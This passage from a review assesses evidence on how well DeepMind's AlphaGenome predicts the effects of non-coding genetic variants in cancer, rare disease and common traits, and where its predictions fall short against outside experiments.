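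2. MYB brings a partner protein, CBP, which probably opens the chromatin by adding a chemical mark called H3K27ac to the nearby histones.
3. Other transcription factors, including RUNX1, GATA3 and the TAL1 protein itself, attach close by. The result is an unusually large enhancer, more than 20,000 letters long.
4. The enhancer makes the cell copy TAL1 into RNA. Because the TAL1 protein is one of those attached to the enhancer, the gene probably helps to keep itself on.

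The experimenters confirmed the cause in a leukaemia cell line by cutting out about 180 DNA letters around the mutation. Cells that lost the mutated copy of this stretch stopped making RNA from their own TAL1 gene, while cells that lost only the normal copy kept making it. They published these results in 2014, more than a decade before AlphaGenome.

### What AlphaGenome predicted

DeepMind's team tested three groups of TAL1 mutations: those before the gene, a single-letter change inside it, and mutations that create an enhancer after it. The team looked most closely at a C-to-ACG mutation from the first group. AlphaGenome predicted active histone marks at the mutated spot, more TAL1 RNA, and more H3K36me3, a mark found along genes that a cell is actively copying.

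Almost any insertion might change the prediction a little, so the team compared the cancer mutations with controls. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* describes how the team shuffled the letters of each insertion to make control mutations of the same length. For the single-letter change, the team used the other possible letters at that position. The real cancer mutations raised predicted TAL1 expression more than the controls did. The difference was largest in the thymus, where T cells mature, and in immature blood cells, as expected for this disease.

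The team then ran in silico mutagenesis on both versions of the DNA. In normal DNA, no change within 40 letters of the site affected predicted TAL1 expression. In the mutated DNA, changes to the new MYB motif did, as did changes to a second motif nearby, of a kind that the ETS family of transcription factors recognises. The second motif's role is unknown. It is the closest the test came to a discovery, though the 2014 experimenters had already noticed a likely ETS1 site in the area. Researchers could test whether the motif affects TAL1 expression by destroying it in leukaemia cells and measuring TAL1 RNA.

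DeepMind's result is good evidence that AlphaGenome has learned what a MYB motif can do in blood cells. But the team already knew the mutation, the gene and the relevant tissue. A researcher with a new patient's tumour knows none of these and has to choose among thousands of mutations. One expert said of the *Nature* paper, in a comment published by the Science Media Centre, that the model "does not uncover new findings about genes or biology."

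### What researchers with early access said

Marc Mansour, who helped uncover the TAL1 mechanism, has said the most about using AlphaGenome in cancer research. In Avsec and Latysheva's launch post, he said that it is extremely hard to work out which non-coding variants matter, especially at scale. In January 2026, Health Tech World's *Google DeepMind launches AlphaGenome AI to decode disease genes* reported that he called the model a "step change" in his work to find genetic drivers of cancer.

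Mansour has good reason to want such a tool, because in many leukaemias that overproduce TAL1, nobody knows what switched the gene on. His comments describe how he works but don't name a new driver that the model helped him find. Caleb Lareau of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center also praised the model in the launch post, but didn't mention a cancer project. Both statements support the claim that cancer researchers find AlphaGenome useful, but neither is evidence of how often its suggestions are right.

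### What outside groups found

Three studies by outside groups give enough detail to judge what the model contributed.

| Cancer | What the group examined | What AlphaGenome contributed | Evidence used to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-ALL | Mutations at one site after TAL1 | It failed to predict effects that the group had observed | The group's own laboratory experiments |
| Glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 777 single-letter changes near the start of TERT | It ranked a known driver 14th | An earlier laboratory experiment |
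| 23 cancers | 6,983 inherited risk variants | It supplied predictions for a combined ranking | Existing gene-expression data |

The T-ALL study is the most informative because the group had worked out by experiment what the mutations do. *Reactivation of a TAL1 progenitor cell enhancer region by non-coding somatic variants* concerns a site 29,000 letters after the usual start of TAL1. Mutations there occur in 6% of T-ALLs that express the gene. Some create a new MYB motif, while others duplicate a stretch of DNA that already contains one.

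The group showed that MYB, GATA3 and RUNX1 attach to the site and that the mutated sequence acts as an enhancer. The mutated chromosome also produces a short version of TAL1 RNA that starts partway through the gene. Blood stem cells normally make this short version. AlphaGenome predicted neither the enhancer activity nor the short RNA.

This seems to conflict with DeepMind's test, which also included mutations after the gene, but both results could be right. A mutation beats a shuffled control if its predicted effect is larger than a random insertion's, and that effect may still be far too small to suggest an active enhancer. The duplications also differ from the small insertions that DeepMind examined most closely. Either way, a researcher who had relied on AlphaGenome to screen these patients could have discarded the mutation that mattered.

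The model did better on TERT, a gene that helps cancer cells keep dividing. Its C228T mutation, which creates a motif for ETS transcription factors, is the most common non-coding driver in human cancer. An earlier experiment measured the effects of 777 single-letter changes in the DNA that controls TERT, and C228T had the strongest effect in glioblastoma cells. AlphaGenome correctly predicted that C228T increases the gene's expression, but ranked it 14th.

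A laboratory that tested AlphaGenome's top 20 of the 777 variants would have found the driver, C228T, which ranked 14th. That is a good result for choosing what to test, although *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* presents it as a demotion. The study used each variant's largest predicted effect across about 400 tracks rather than restricting the prediction to brain tumour cells, and a closer match to the cell type might have moved C228T up or down. The correlation between predicted and measured ranks was 0.52 in glioblastoma cells, so the order of the other variants was only moderately reliable.

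### Inherited risk variants

The largest of the three studies is about inherited variants that slightly raise or lower a person's chance of developing cancer. Geneticists look for these variants by comparing the DNA of many people with and without the disease. However, people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so geneticists often can't tell from the comparison which one has the effect.

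*A pan-cancer regulatory atlas of 6,983 GWAS variants prioritizes recurrent regulatory annotations* combined AlphaGenome's predictions with existing maps of enhancers and motifs. About 70% of the variants were outside any known regulatory element, 28% were in enhancers and 1.4% were in promoters, the regulatory regions at the starts of genes. The variants in enhancers had predicted effects 1.9 times as large as those of 6,626 control variants with similar positions, and the variants in promoters had predicted effects 7.8 times as large. Some of this difference may be due to location alone, because almost any variant in an enhancer or promoter is likely to have a larger predicted effect.

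The study turned the combined evidence into a score called RegVar. In a test involving cancer genes, RegVar scored 0.65 to 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CADD, a widely used measure of how harmful a variant is, scored 0.499. RegVar would still put a pair of variants in the wrong order about a third of the time.

A second test used 2,626 groups of neighbouring variants linked to gene expression. RegVar's top-ranked variant was the statistically most likely cause in 47.3% of them. According to the preprint, this test isn't fully independent, because it uses GTEx data and AlphaGenome was also trained on expression data. The study also suggests that several transcription factors, including NF-κB and STAT1, may matter across cancers. It describes these hypotheses as exploratory, and AlphaGenome was one of several sources of evidence for them.

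Laboratories can test lists of this size. Mackie, Kemp and colleagues (2026), in *Massively parallel functional profiling prioritizes breast cancer risk variants and implicates CCDC88C*, screened 5,116 inherited breast cancer variants without using AlphaGenome. They put short pieces of DNA containing each version of a variant into breast cancer cells and measured how much RNA each piece produced. Of the 4,732 variants with usable results, 709 significantly changed the amount of RNA, nearly all by less than 20%.

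One variant, rs7153397, increased activity by 80%. When the researchers used a CRISPR-based method to silence the DNA around it, the cells made less RNA from the gene CCDC88C, while the amount from the neighbouring genes they checked didn't change. The comparison of patients' DNA could not have singled out this variant, because people always inherit it with another nearby variant, which had no significant effect in the experiment.

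A similar experiment could show whether the variants RegVar ranks highest alter gene activity, although covering 23 cancers would require many different cell types. Mackie and colleagues tested pieces of only 270 letters in one cell line, so they could miss effects that depend on more distant DNA, which AlphaGenome could help identify. Variants that score highly in both the model and the experiment would be good candidates for slower tests that edit the DNA of living cells.

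### Why tumours are a hard case

Adult cancers average about 6 mutations per million letters, according to *GenVarFormer* (2025), which presents a model for predicting gene expression from cancer mutations. In a genome of 3 billion letters, that comes to about 18,000 mutations. Most are passengers. If the 18,000 were a random sample of single-letter changes, about 180 would have an AVI score of at least 20, because that score marks the top 1%.

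Another drawback of the AVI score for this purpose is that DeepMind trained it on how common variants are in the population, while tumours evolve under different pressures. A mutation that makes one blood cell divide faster can drive a leukaemia even if the training data contain little evidence about such changes. AlphaGenome's predictions for the suspected gene and tissue are a better guide.

Even a correct prediction doesn't prove that a mutation is a driver. Non-coding drivers probably work by changing gene expression, but a mutation can do that without helping the tumour. Looking for mutations that recur in many patients helps, though some recur just because their positions mutate easily. This search can also leave far too many candidates: *DeepVRegulome* (2025), which used a different AI model on 190 glioblastomas, found thousands of recurrent variants with a high predicted impact.

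A more promising approach is to start from a gene with abnormal activity. The researchers who found the first TAL1 mutations began with leukaemias that overproduced TAL1 from only one of the two chromosome copies, then searched the nearby DNA for the cause. A typical adult tumour has about 6 mutations per million letters, so only about six fall within AlphaGenome's million-letter window around such a gene. The model can rank those six, and a laboratory can edit them out one at a time. Without RNA measurements from the same tumour, a researcher would have to consider all 18,000 mutations in its genome.

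This approach can still fail if the tumour has rearranged its chromosomes. In about a quarter of T-ALLs, a deletion of 80,000 letters joins TAL1 to the control region of a neighbouring gene that is active almost everywhere. This deletion is several times as common as the small insertions DeepMind tested. *Pyjacker identifies enhancer hijacking events in acute myeloid leukemia* describes a similar problem in another blood cancer, where a large deletion in chromosome 7 can bring an enhancer of CDK6 close to MNX1 and activate MNX1 when it should be silent.

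To study such a case with AlphaGenome, a researcher has to work out where the chromosome broke and assemble the new sequence by hand, and DeepMind hasn't benchmarked the model on this kind of prediction. Scoring each small mutation against the reference genome would miss the cause.

The last difficulty is that a mutation's effect depends on which proteins the cell makes, and tumours often make an abnormal mix. When experimenters put mutated TAL1 enhancer DNA into leukaemia cells, it was 3 to 14 times as active as the normal version. In a cell line derived from kidney, the mutations made no difference, presumably because those cells lack the right transcription factors.

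AlphaGenome's training data include cancer cells, such as the leukaemia line K562, but a cell line can't represent every patient. Even people with the same subtype of leukaemia can have different enhancers switched on. AlphaGenome 2 could help, because it can use RNA measurements from the tumour itself, though some cancer cells may be too unlike its training data. A sensible first step would be to test it on the mutations 29,000 letters after TAL1, using RNA from the patients' own leukaemia cells.

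## What studies of brain disorders, rare disease and common traits found

AlphaGenome has helped researchers find the likely genetic cause of disease in a few patients whom earlier tests had not diagnosed. The two best-documented cases are a patient with severe epilepsy and two siblings with early-onset parkinsonism. In both cases, the variant disrupts splicing. The Atlas has also helped link rare non-coding variants to protein levels in blood. No comparable result seems to exist yet for Alzheimer's disease, ALS, autism or psychiatric conditions.

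Some of this work came from DeepMind's own collaborators. No outside group appears to have repeated any of it.

| Subject | DeepMind's part | Evidence beyond the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Severe epilepsy (DNM1) | The researchers worked with DeepMind and contributed to the Atlas | Splicing measured in five cell lines |
| Early-onset parkinsonism (PLA2G6) | None apparent | RNA from an unrelated carrier |
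| A case from the Undiagnosed Hackathon | Unclear | Gene expression measured in heart and nerve cells |
| Ankylosing spondylitis | None apparent | Statistical analysis of patients' DNA |
| RhD blood group | None apparent | Laboratory experiments |
| Blood proteins and body mass index | The lead researcher worked with DeepMind and contributed to the Atlas | Statistical association in UK Biobank |

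### The DNM1 case

Epileptic encephalopathies are severe epilepsies, usually beginning in early childhood, that also impair development. Some patients have a fault in the gene DNM1, whose protein pinches off vesicles, the membrane bubbles that nerve cells use to store and release chemical signals. One faulty copy of the gene is enough to cause disease, because the abnormal protein interferes with the normal protein from the other copy. Parthasarathy, Ruggiero and colleagues, in *A recurrent de novo splice site variant involving DNM1 exon 10a causes*, had already traced the disease in some patients to a splicing fault in this gene.

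Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, re-examined several unsolved cases with the GREGoR Consortium, which studies unexplained rare disorders. The team used the AVI score to rank variants that earlier research had overlooked. In a patient with epileptic encephalopathy, the ranking led them to a variant in the DNM1 gene.

Kahn reported that splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's score. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site in a version of the gene found only in the brain. When a cell cuts the RNA at this site, it keeps 39 letters that it would normally discard. Every three letters code for one building block of the protein, so the protein gains 13 building blocks and the cell still reads the rest of the message correctly. The cell therefore makes an otherwise complete protein with an abnormal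 insert. This fits the known disease mechanism, in which an abnormal protein interferes with the normal one.

Earlier RNA sequencing of blood samples had been inconclusive because blood cells barely make the affected part of the RNA. Doctors can rarely take brain tissue, so a prediction for the brain was especially useful.

To test the prediction, the team altered a stretch of 265 letters in DNM1 and measured how often five cell lines used the alternative splice site. According to Switzerland Omics, it tested 796 variants, about the number of single-letter changes possible in a stretch that long. The experiments confirmed that the patient's variant alters splicing as predicted, and found nearby variants with much the same effect. The patient's variant then moved to "likely pathogenic", the second-highest of the five categories geneticists use. The link between the longer protein and the patient's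 seizures still rests on what researchers already knew about DNM1.

Older splicing models predicted the results of this experiment almost as well as AlphaGenome. On a scale where 1 is perfect, AlphaGenome's splicing score was 0.943, SpliceAI's 0.940 and Pangolin's 0.939. A careful search with SpliceAI might have found the same variant. AlphaGenome's advantage was probably the AVI score rather than more accurate splicing prediction. The AVI score let the researchers compare a splicing variant with every other kind of variant in the patient's genome, and they used the breakdown of the score to choose which experiment to run.

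### How often the ranking finds the cause

The DNM1 variant is the only diagnosis Google DeepMind described when it launched the Atlas, and nobody has published how many unsolved cases the team tried. A test on GREGoR cases that researchers had already solved gives a rough idea of the success rate. AVI ranked the known causal variant among the patient's top 50 candidates in 29.5% of these cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD, the older measure of how harmful a variant is.

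AVI more than doubled the success rate, but a researcher who stopped after 50 candidates would still have missed the cause in about 7 out of 10 cases. The success rate is probably lower for unsolved cases, because standard methods have already solved many of the easier ones. Some patients have a cause that no ranking of small variants can reveal, such as a large rearrangement of a chromosome.

The AVI score does not consider a patient's symptoms. Doctors often know which genes could explain a condition, so researchers who rank only the variants near those genes have far fewer variants to search.

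### The missing variant in a family with parkinsonism

One family's case shows how much it helps to know which gene to examine. Two siblings had early-onset parkinsonism (the slowness, stiffness and tremor typical of Parkinson's disease), psychiatric symptoms and problems with automatic body functions. Their symptoms matched a disorder caused by faults in the gene PLA2G6. The disorder is recessive, so a patient must have a fault in both copies of the gene, but earlier tests had found only one fault, a variant that changes a single building block of the protein. Those tests included sequencing of the protein-coding DNA and of the whole genome, and a search for missing or duplicated pieces of genes.

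*AlphaGenome identifies a deep intronic variant in a family with PLA2G6-associated neurodegeneration*, a 2026 preprint, describes the search for the other fault. The researchers looked within a million letters of PLA2G6 for non-coding variants that both siblings shared with their father, presumably because the known variant came from the mother, so the missing one had to come from the father. This left 91 variants, which AlphaGenome can score in about a minute and a half.

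AlphaGenome identified a G-to-A change 355 letters into one of the gene's introns, the stretches that cells normally cut out of the RNA. It predicted that this change creates a false splice site and could make the cell include a false exon of 160 letters. Because 160 is not a multiple of three, unlike the 39 extra letters in DNM1, the cell would misread everything after the false exon, and the protein would almost certainly not work.

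AlphaGenome also predicted that the splicing fault would be detectable in blood, which made it much easier to check than the one in DNM1. The researchers examined RNA data from an unrelated person who carried the same variant and found fragments that spanned the predicted false junction. The siblings received their diagnosis nearly two decades after their symptoms began.

Because the carrier was unrelated, the fault is less likely to come from another variant that runs in the family. But RNA from the siblings would be stronger evidence, and it could also show how much normal RNA their cells still make from the father's copy of the gene.

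The preprint recommends adding AlphaGenome to the routine search for rare-disease diagnoses. Many laboratories could copy the approach in research, though Google bans clinical use. The approach works best in cases like this one, where doctors recognise the disorder, know the gene and have found one of two expected faults. When a patient has unfamiliar symptoms, doctors may have no such reason to narrow the search from several million variants to 91.

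### A diagnosis involving gene expression

At the Undiagnosed Hackathon in September 2025, researchers used AlphaGenome to study patients about whom they had much less information. The Wilhelm Foundation, a charity for people with undiagnosed diseases, organised the three-day event. More than 100 researchers worked on 29 conditions, according to Briefly's *How DeepMind's genome AI could help solve rare disease mysteries*, an excerpt from a *Nature* news story.

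*How DeepMind's genome AI could help solve rare disease mysteries*, a short summary by AllMind, describes a diagnosis that AlphaGenome supported by predicting that a non-coding mutation would affect only some cell types. Experiments then showed that the mutation altered gene expression in heart cells but not nerve cells, which matched the patient's symptoms.

This success was harder to achieve than those in the two splicing cases, because AlphaGenome is less accurate at predicting how gene expression differs between cell types. But it is a single case, and the event wasn't designed to measure what the model added. Illumina's *When a worldwide community comes together* (2025) describes how families also had help from whole-genome sequencing, other AI tools and rare-disease specialists, so even a full count of the diagnoses would not show how many depended on AlphaGenome.

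### Why common brain disorders are harder

Published evidence on the common neurodegenerative diseases still seems to come mainly from direct measurements of brain cells. For psychiatric conditions, there is so far little beyond expectations. Jonathan Sebat, for example, expects the Atlas to streamline his laboratory's work.

A rare disorder may have one cause with a large effect, but the usual forms of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease involve many variants. Most of these variants change a person's risk only slightly, and each may act in only one kind of brain cell.

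Many of the variants linked to Alzheimer's disease lie in DNA that regulates genes in microglia, the brain's immune cells. *Regulatory landscape of Alzheimer’s disease variants in human microglia* tested 11,550 candidate regulatory sequences in human microglia grown from stem cells and in a long-lived laboratory line of human microglia. Only 7% of the variants that changed a sequence's activity did so in both. Some of that mismatch may be noise, since a variant can narrowly reach statistical significance in one experiment and narrowly miss it in the other. Even so, a prediction that is right for one kind of microglia could easily be wrong for another.

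AlphaGenome is at a disadvantage in studies of microglia. They make up a small share of the cells in brain tissue, so the bulk measurements the model was trained on mostly reflect other cells. AlphaGenome 2 should suit this work better, but researchers have had it only since November 2026.

Researchers could test either model on new data from Parkinson's disease. *Modeling cis-regulatory variation in human brain enhancers across a large Parkinson's Disease* examined two brain regions from 190 donors, 75 of whom had the disease. It combined each donor's genome with measurements from individual cell nuclei and found 53,841 variants that change how accessible an enhancer is in particular cell types. Researchers could use AlphaGenome to predict the direction of each effect and count how often the prediction matches the measurement.

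*Massive-scale single-nucleus multi-omics identifies novel rare noncoding drivers of Parkinson’s disease* used machine-learning models of specific cell types to predict which rare variants alter gene regulation. It then tested whether people with Parkinson's disease carry more of those variants near certain genes. One region it highlighted surrounds the gene LRFN2. For that region, it used a model of neurons that respond to dopamine, the chemical signal that runs short in the disease. Some of the associations also appeared in UK Biobank, a separate collection of volunteers' DNA and health data.

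Studies of common conditions also produce long lists of candidate variants. A member of the forum Science for ME planned, in the thread *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome 2026 Avsec et al*, to score about 300 variants with the strongest links to ME/CFS, or chronic fatigue syndrome, in the genetic study DecodeME. The researchers who studied the PLA2G6 family had fewer than a third as many variants, and they also knew which gene to examine and what kind of fault to look for.

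### Explaining variants that other methods had found

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using statistics to choose the variants and AlphaGenome to suggest what they do. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* did this for an inflammatory disease of the spine. It used four statistical methods to estimate which variant in each risk region was most likely to be the cause. Five variants had a probability above 50% according to at least three of the methods, and it ran only those five through AlphaGenome.

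The statistical methods gave the variants near the genes B3GNT2 and NKAPL a probability of 100%, and the one near ACTB 75%. AlphaGenome instead estimates how each variant changes gene regulation. Even if the ACTB variant had the largest predicted effect, that alone wouldn't make it the best candidate for causing the disease, because ACTB is active in almost every cell type and a variant that affects it could score highly on many tracks. Such predictions are most useful for choosing the next laboratory test.

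Choosing which gene and cell to study is much easier for a simpler trait, such as RhD blood group. The gene RHD encodes the RhD protein, whose presence on red blood cells makes a person's blood group "positive". *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* used the preview version of AlphaGenome to predict how non-coding variants affect RNA from this gene, and paired the predictions with laboratory work. It restricted the predictions to K562, a cell line that expresses RHD and that laboratories can grow to test the predictions.

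### Why grouping rare variants helps

Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter used the Atlas to look for rare variants with effects that a conventional analysis would miss. He worked with whole genomes from UK Biobank, which has recruited about half a million volunteers. The main analysis covered only variants with a frequency below 0.1%, and blood levels of 2,028 proteins in up to 54,189 volunteers.

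If only five people carry a variant, their protein levels may be unusual by chance. Geneticists therefore group the rare variants in a region and compare everyone who carries any of them with everyone else. In the simplest version, the strength of the signal is roughly:

*signal ÷ random error = average effect × √(number of carriers)*

Here the effect is in standard deviations, a measure of how much protein levels normally vary between people.

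Suppose a region contains 100 rare variants, each carried by five people. Four of the variants lower the protein's level by 1.7 standard deviations, and the other 96 do nothing. The average drop among all 500 carriers is only 0.068 standard deviations, about 1.5 times the random error, which could easily be chance. If a researcher keeps only the four active variants, 20 carriers remain, but their average drop is 1.7 standard deviations, or 7.6 times the random error.

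If a poor filter also kept four variants but only one of them was active, the ratio would be 1.9, hardly better than with no filter. An increase in the number of associations is therefore evidence that a filter tends to keep the right variants.

Hawkes kept the variants that AlphaGenome or the AVI score placed in the top 1%, then applied established statistical tests. Filtering with the Atlas produced 22% more independent associations between groups of rare non-coding variants and protein levels. After Hawkes and his colleagues accounted for individual variants already known to affect the proteins, 241 groups remained significant, and 177 of these came from the Atlas filters.

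With the Atlas filters, more of the associations came from burden tests and a test called SKAT, and fewer came from one of the ACAT tests. Burden tests work best when most variants in a group push the protein level in the same direction, while SKAT also works when the directions are mixed. ACAT tests can detect a group in which only a few variants matter. The shift is what one would expect if the filters had removed many of the inactive variants.

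### The proteins PLA2G7 and EGLN1

The clearest example is PLA2G7, a gene whose protein has been linked to ageing. Switzerland Omics reports that the result for a region just before the gene changed with the filter. The P value is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the one observed if the variants had no effect.

| Filter | Rare variants kept | Best P value |
|---|---|---|
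| None | 526 | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ |
| JARVIS, an older score for non-coding variants | 33 | 3.59 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Top 1% by AVI score | 4 | 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ |

Without a filter, the association was too weak to pass the study's threshold, which was strict because the study ran so many tests. JARVIS improved the P value about 300-fold and AVI improved it about 200-fold more, so JARVIS, the older score, provided a good part of the gain. AVI's more practical advantage was leaving only four variants, few enough for a laboratory to edit into cells one at a time.

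People with one of these four variants had, on average, 1.73 standard deviations less of the protein, a very large effect for non-coding variants. The effect size and P value imply that about 20 people, perhaps fewer, carried any of the four. The P value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but with so few carriers the size of the effect is uncertain. The result also doesn't show that all four variants are active.

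Hawkes found another association for EGLN1, a protein that helps cells sense oxygen. Google DeepMind says the analysis pinpointed variants "driving the abundance" of both proteins. That claim is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, because an association doesn't show whether a variant closes the chromatin, blocks a transcription factor or does something else. The AVI score also includes evolutionary conservation, so an association that AVI helped to find can't be attributed to AlphaGenome alone. Editing the four PLA2G7 variants into suitable cells and measuring the gene's RNA would test the predictions directly.

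### From protein levels to body mass index

Protein levels are a favourable case for this method because a variant near a gene can strongly and directly affect how much protein the gene produces. Body mass index (BMI) depends on many genes, as well as on diet, exercise and illness, so each variant's effect is usually much smaller and harder to detect.

Hawkes nevertheless applied the same idea to hundreds of millions of non-coding variants in UK Biobank. By focusing on the 1% that the Atlas predicts will have the largest effects, he identified 19 regions of the genome linked to BMI. An association with a region doesn't show which variant is responsible, which gene it affects or which tissue it acts in. Some variants might influence appetite through the brain, and others how fat cells store energy.

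DeepMind and the University of Exeter present the regions as leads for further research. Other geneticists could look for the same associations in All of Us, a large American collection of genetic and health data. Any region whose association was also found there would be a much better candidate for laboratory work.

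## Where the predictions hold and where they fail

AlphaGenome's predictions are most reliable for splicing and for variants close to a gene. Scientists outside DeepMind have found them much weaker for distant enhancers and for differences between people, and several complain that the model doesn't distinguish well between related cell types. DeepMind designed AlphaGenome 2 to improve on this last weakness, but nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of it yet.

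### The Sanger Institute's test

Ben Lehner at the Wellcome Sanger Institute described the largest outside test, which included more than half a million new experiments. The larger of the two published reporter experiments described below covered about 39,000 variants. Lehner said the model performs very well but gave no figures, so researchers can't tell whether it did as well far from genes as near them. He has some research funding from DeepMind, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper on Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome*.

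He called the model "far from perfect" and wants laboratories to produce better training data quickly and cheaply and share them with everyone. He thinks the shortage of such data is the main obstacle. If he is right, a better model design alone will bring only limited improvement.

Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London said he would treat DeepMind's results as promising rather than final until more groups had reproduced them and there were robust tests with rules fixed in advance. Fixing the rules matters a good deal with AlphaGenome because testers have to choose among thousands of tracks and decide whether to average them or take the largest effect. In some of the outside tests, these choices probably put the model at a disadvantage.

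### Distant enhancers

*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*, the outside preprint that ranked the TERT mutations, compared AlphaGenome's predictions with published reporter assays of 15 promoters and enhancers that lie at different distances from genes. In a reporter assay, researchers place a short piece of regulatory DNA next to a gene whose output is easy to measure, put both into cells, and compare versions of the piece that differ by one letter. The assays covered 20,549 single-letter variants.

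For each piece of DNA, the preprint compared how widely the predicted effects varied with how widely the measured effects varied. A ratio of 1 would mean that the predictions had the right spread. It also calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings. Grouping its results by distance from the start of the gene gives this picture:

| Distance from the gene's start | Pieces of DNA | Median ratio of predicted to measured spread | Median rank correlation |
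|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 letters | 8 | 2.26 | 0.4 |
| Just under 10,000 letters | 2 | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| About 12,000 to 335,000 letters | 5 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

AlphaGenome tended to exaggerate the differences between variants near genes and predicted almost no differences between variants far from them, so the preprint warns against comparing raw scores across the genome. When all 20,549 variants were ranked on a single scale, AlphaGenome put an active variant above an inactive one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

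The spread ratios probably make the problem look worse than it is. A reporter assay moves an enhancer next to the gene it acts on. In a real chromosome, the enhancer may be 100,000 letters away and share control of the gene with several other enhancers, so one changed letter should have less effect there. A correct model would therefore predict somewhat smaller effects at greater distances, and the preprint acknowledges that reporter results need not match effects on the native gene.

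The rank correlations are harder to explain away, because shrinking every prediction by the same factor leaves the order unchanged. Weak experimental signals could account for some of the low values, but not the one for the SORT1 enhancer, which is 123,000 letters from its gene. Measured effects there varied about as much as in the TERT promoter, yet the correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.52 for TERT. The preprint's claim that AlphaGenome ranks variants well within a given region seems fair for some promoters but generous for the distant enhancers.

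Two choices in the preprint may have lowered its results somewhat. As with TERT, it didn't restrict the predictions to the tissue that best matched each experiment. It also used one of the models DeepMind had trained with part of the genome left out, instead of the whole-genome model that researchers normally use to score variants.

The preprint also suggests a partial remedy. In a separate analysis of 4,800 control variants around 12 genes, the spread of the RNA predictions fell about 25-fold between the promoter and a distance of 100,000 letters, while that of the accessibility predictions fell only about twofold. When a suspicious variant is in a distant enhancer, a researcher should therefore first check whether it changes the enhancer itself, and use other methods to find out which gene the enhancer controls.

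### An experiment in human neurons

Salomon, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger reporter assay in *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*. They made nerve cells from human stem cells and put into them 270-letter pieces of DNA from the regions around more than 500 genes, most of which are linked to brain or heart disease. Of 38,968 variant measurements, 1,018 showed a significant change in RNA output. The team then tested whether several models could pick out those 1,018.

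| Model | Area under the ROC curve (chance = 0.50) | Area under the precision–recall curve (chance = 0.026) |
|---|---|---|
| CADD | 0.52 | 0.029 |
| Enformer | 0.57–0.58 | about 0.034 |
| AlphaGenome | 0.57–0.58 | about 0.034 |
| ChromBPNet, trained on accessibility in these neurons | 0.58 | 0.064 |
| AlphaGenome, fine-tuned on this experiment | 0.78 | 0.27 |

The first measure is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen active variant above a randomly chosen inactive one. The second depends more on how many false positives come with the true positives, so it matters more to a laboratory that can test only the top-ranked variants.

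AlphaGenome did no better than Enformer, its predecessor. ChromBPNet, a much smaller model that predicts only chromatin accessibility, scored nearly twice as high on the second measure. The team had trained ChromBPNet on the same type of neuron, which may have helped, but it also differs from AlphaGenome in what it was trained to predict, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* reports that in DeepMind's own tests, AlphaGenome had narrowly beaten ChromBPNet at predicting accessibility measured by ATAC-seq.

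The comparison put AlphaGenome at somewhat of a disadvantage, though, because Salomon and colleagues averaged its predicted effects over every type of measurement and every cell type, which DeepMind advises against. Using only the tracks from nerve cells might have given better results. The model also did better on more active elements. For variants in the most active quarter of elements, the first measure rose to about 0.72.

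The fine-tuned version gave the most encouraging result. The team kept AlphaGenome's internal representation of DNA fixed, trained a new final stage on part of the experiment, and tested it on the rest. The large improvement means the representation contains useful information about these variants that is missing from the standard predictions. Some of the gain must come from learning how this assay behaves, and Salomon and colleagues say they can't separate that from the benefit of training on the right cell type. Still, a laboratory with a few thousand measurements of its own has a good reason to use the weights and not just the API.

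Their results also affect how researchers should read the AVI score, which DeepMind trained to treat rare variants as more likely to matter. In the neurons, 2.1% of the variants with a frequency above 5% had a significant effect, compared with 3.0% of those seen only once in the gnomAD database. This small gap shrank when the team looked only at rare variants it had chosen at random. A low AVI score is therefore poor evidence that a variant has no effect on gene regulation. The results are still compatible with the score, which estimates harm, because a variant can change a gene's output without harming anyone.

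### Differences between people

A model of gene regulation should be able to predict from two people's DNA which of them makes more RNA from a given gene. This is harder than predicting that liver cells make more of that RNA than skin cells. Two people's DNA around a gene may differ at hundreds of positions, most of which do nothing, and the model has to find the few that matter and add up their effects.

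Earlier models were bad at predicting how gene expression differs between people. In 2023, *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* tested four of them on people whose DNA and RNA had both been measured, and found that they explained little of the variation. Sometimes they got the direction wrong, predicting high expression in the people who had low expression.

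*AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* compared AlphaGenome with Enformer on GTEx data and found it better at predicting the direction of expression, with an odds ratio of 3.0. An odds ratio of 3 is, for example, the difference between a model that is right half the time and one that is right three quarters of the time. For some genes, AlphaGenome correctly predicted the direction where Enformer had it backwards. That is a real advance, but getting the direction right is a fairly low bar, and a doctor or drug developer would also want to know the size of the difference in expression.

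An obvious way to improve the predictions would be to train the models on many people's genomes instead of one reference sequence. *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* tried this with models such as AlphaGenome, which learn to predict laboratory signals, and with genomic language models such as Evo 2, which learn from DNA sequence alone. After this training, the models predicted expression better in new people, but only for genes included in the training. For other genes, neither kind of model could predict how expression differs between people.

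The models had apparently learned which variants matter for particular genes, rather than a general rule for what makes a variant matter. Simpler statistical methods can already identify those variants, one gene at a time, given data from enough people. AlphaGenome is unlikely to be able to predict a patient's gene expression from their whole genome, so using it to assess one variant at a time remains safer.

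### Splicing and disease variants near genes

The predictions are more promising for splicing, where much of the relevant information lies close to the variant. Robert Goldstone of the Francis Crick Institute said in the comments published by the Science Media Centre that AlphaGenome was ready to replace older tools for this task immediately. The RNA evidence in the DNM1 and PLA2G6 cases supports his confidence in the predictions themselves.

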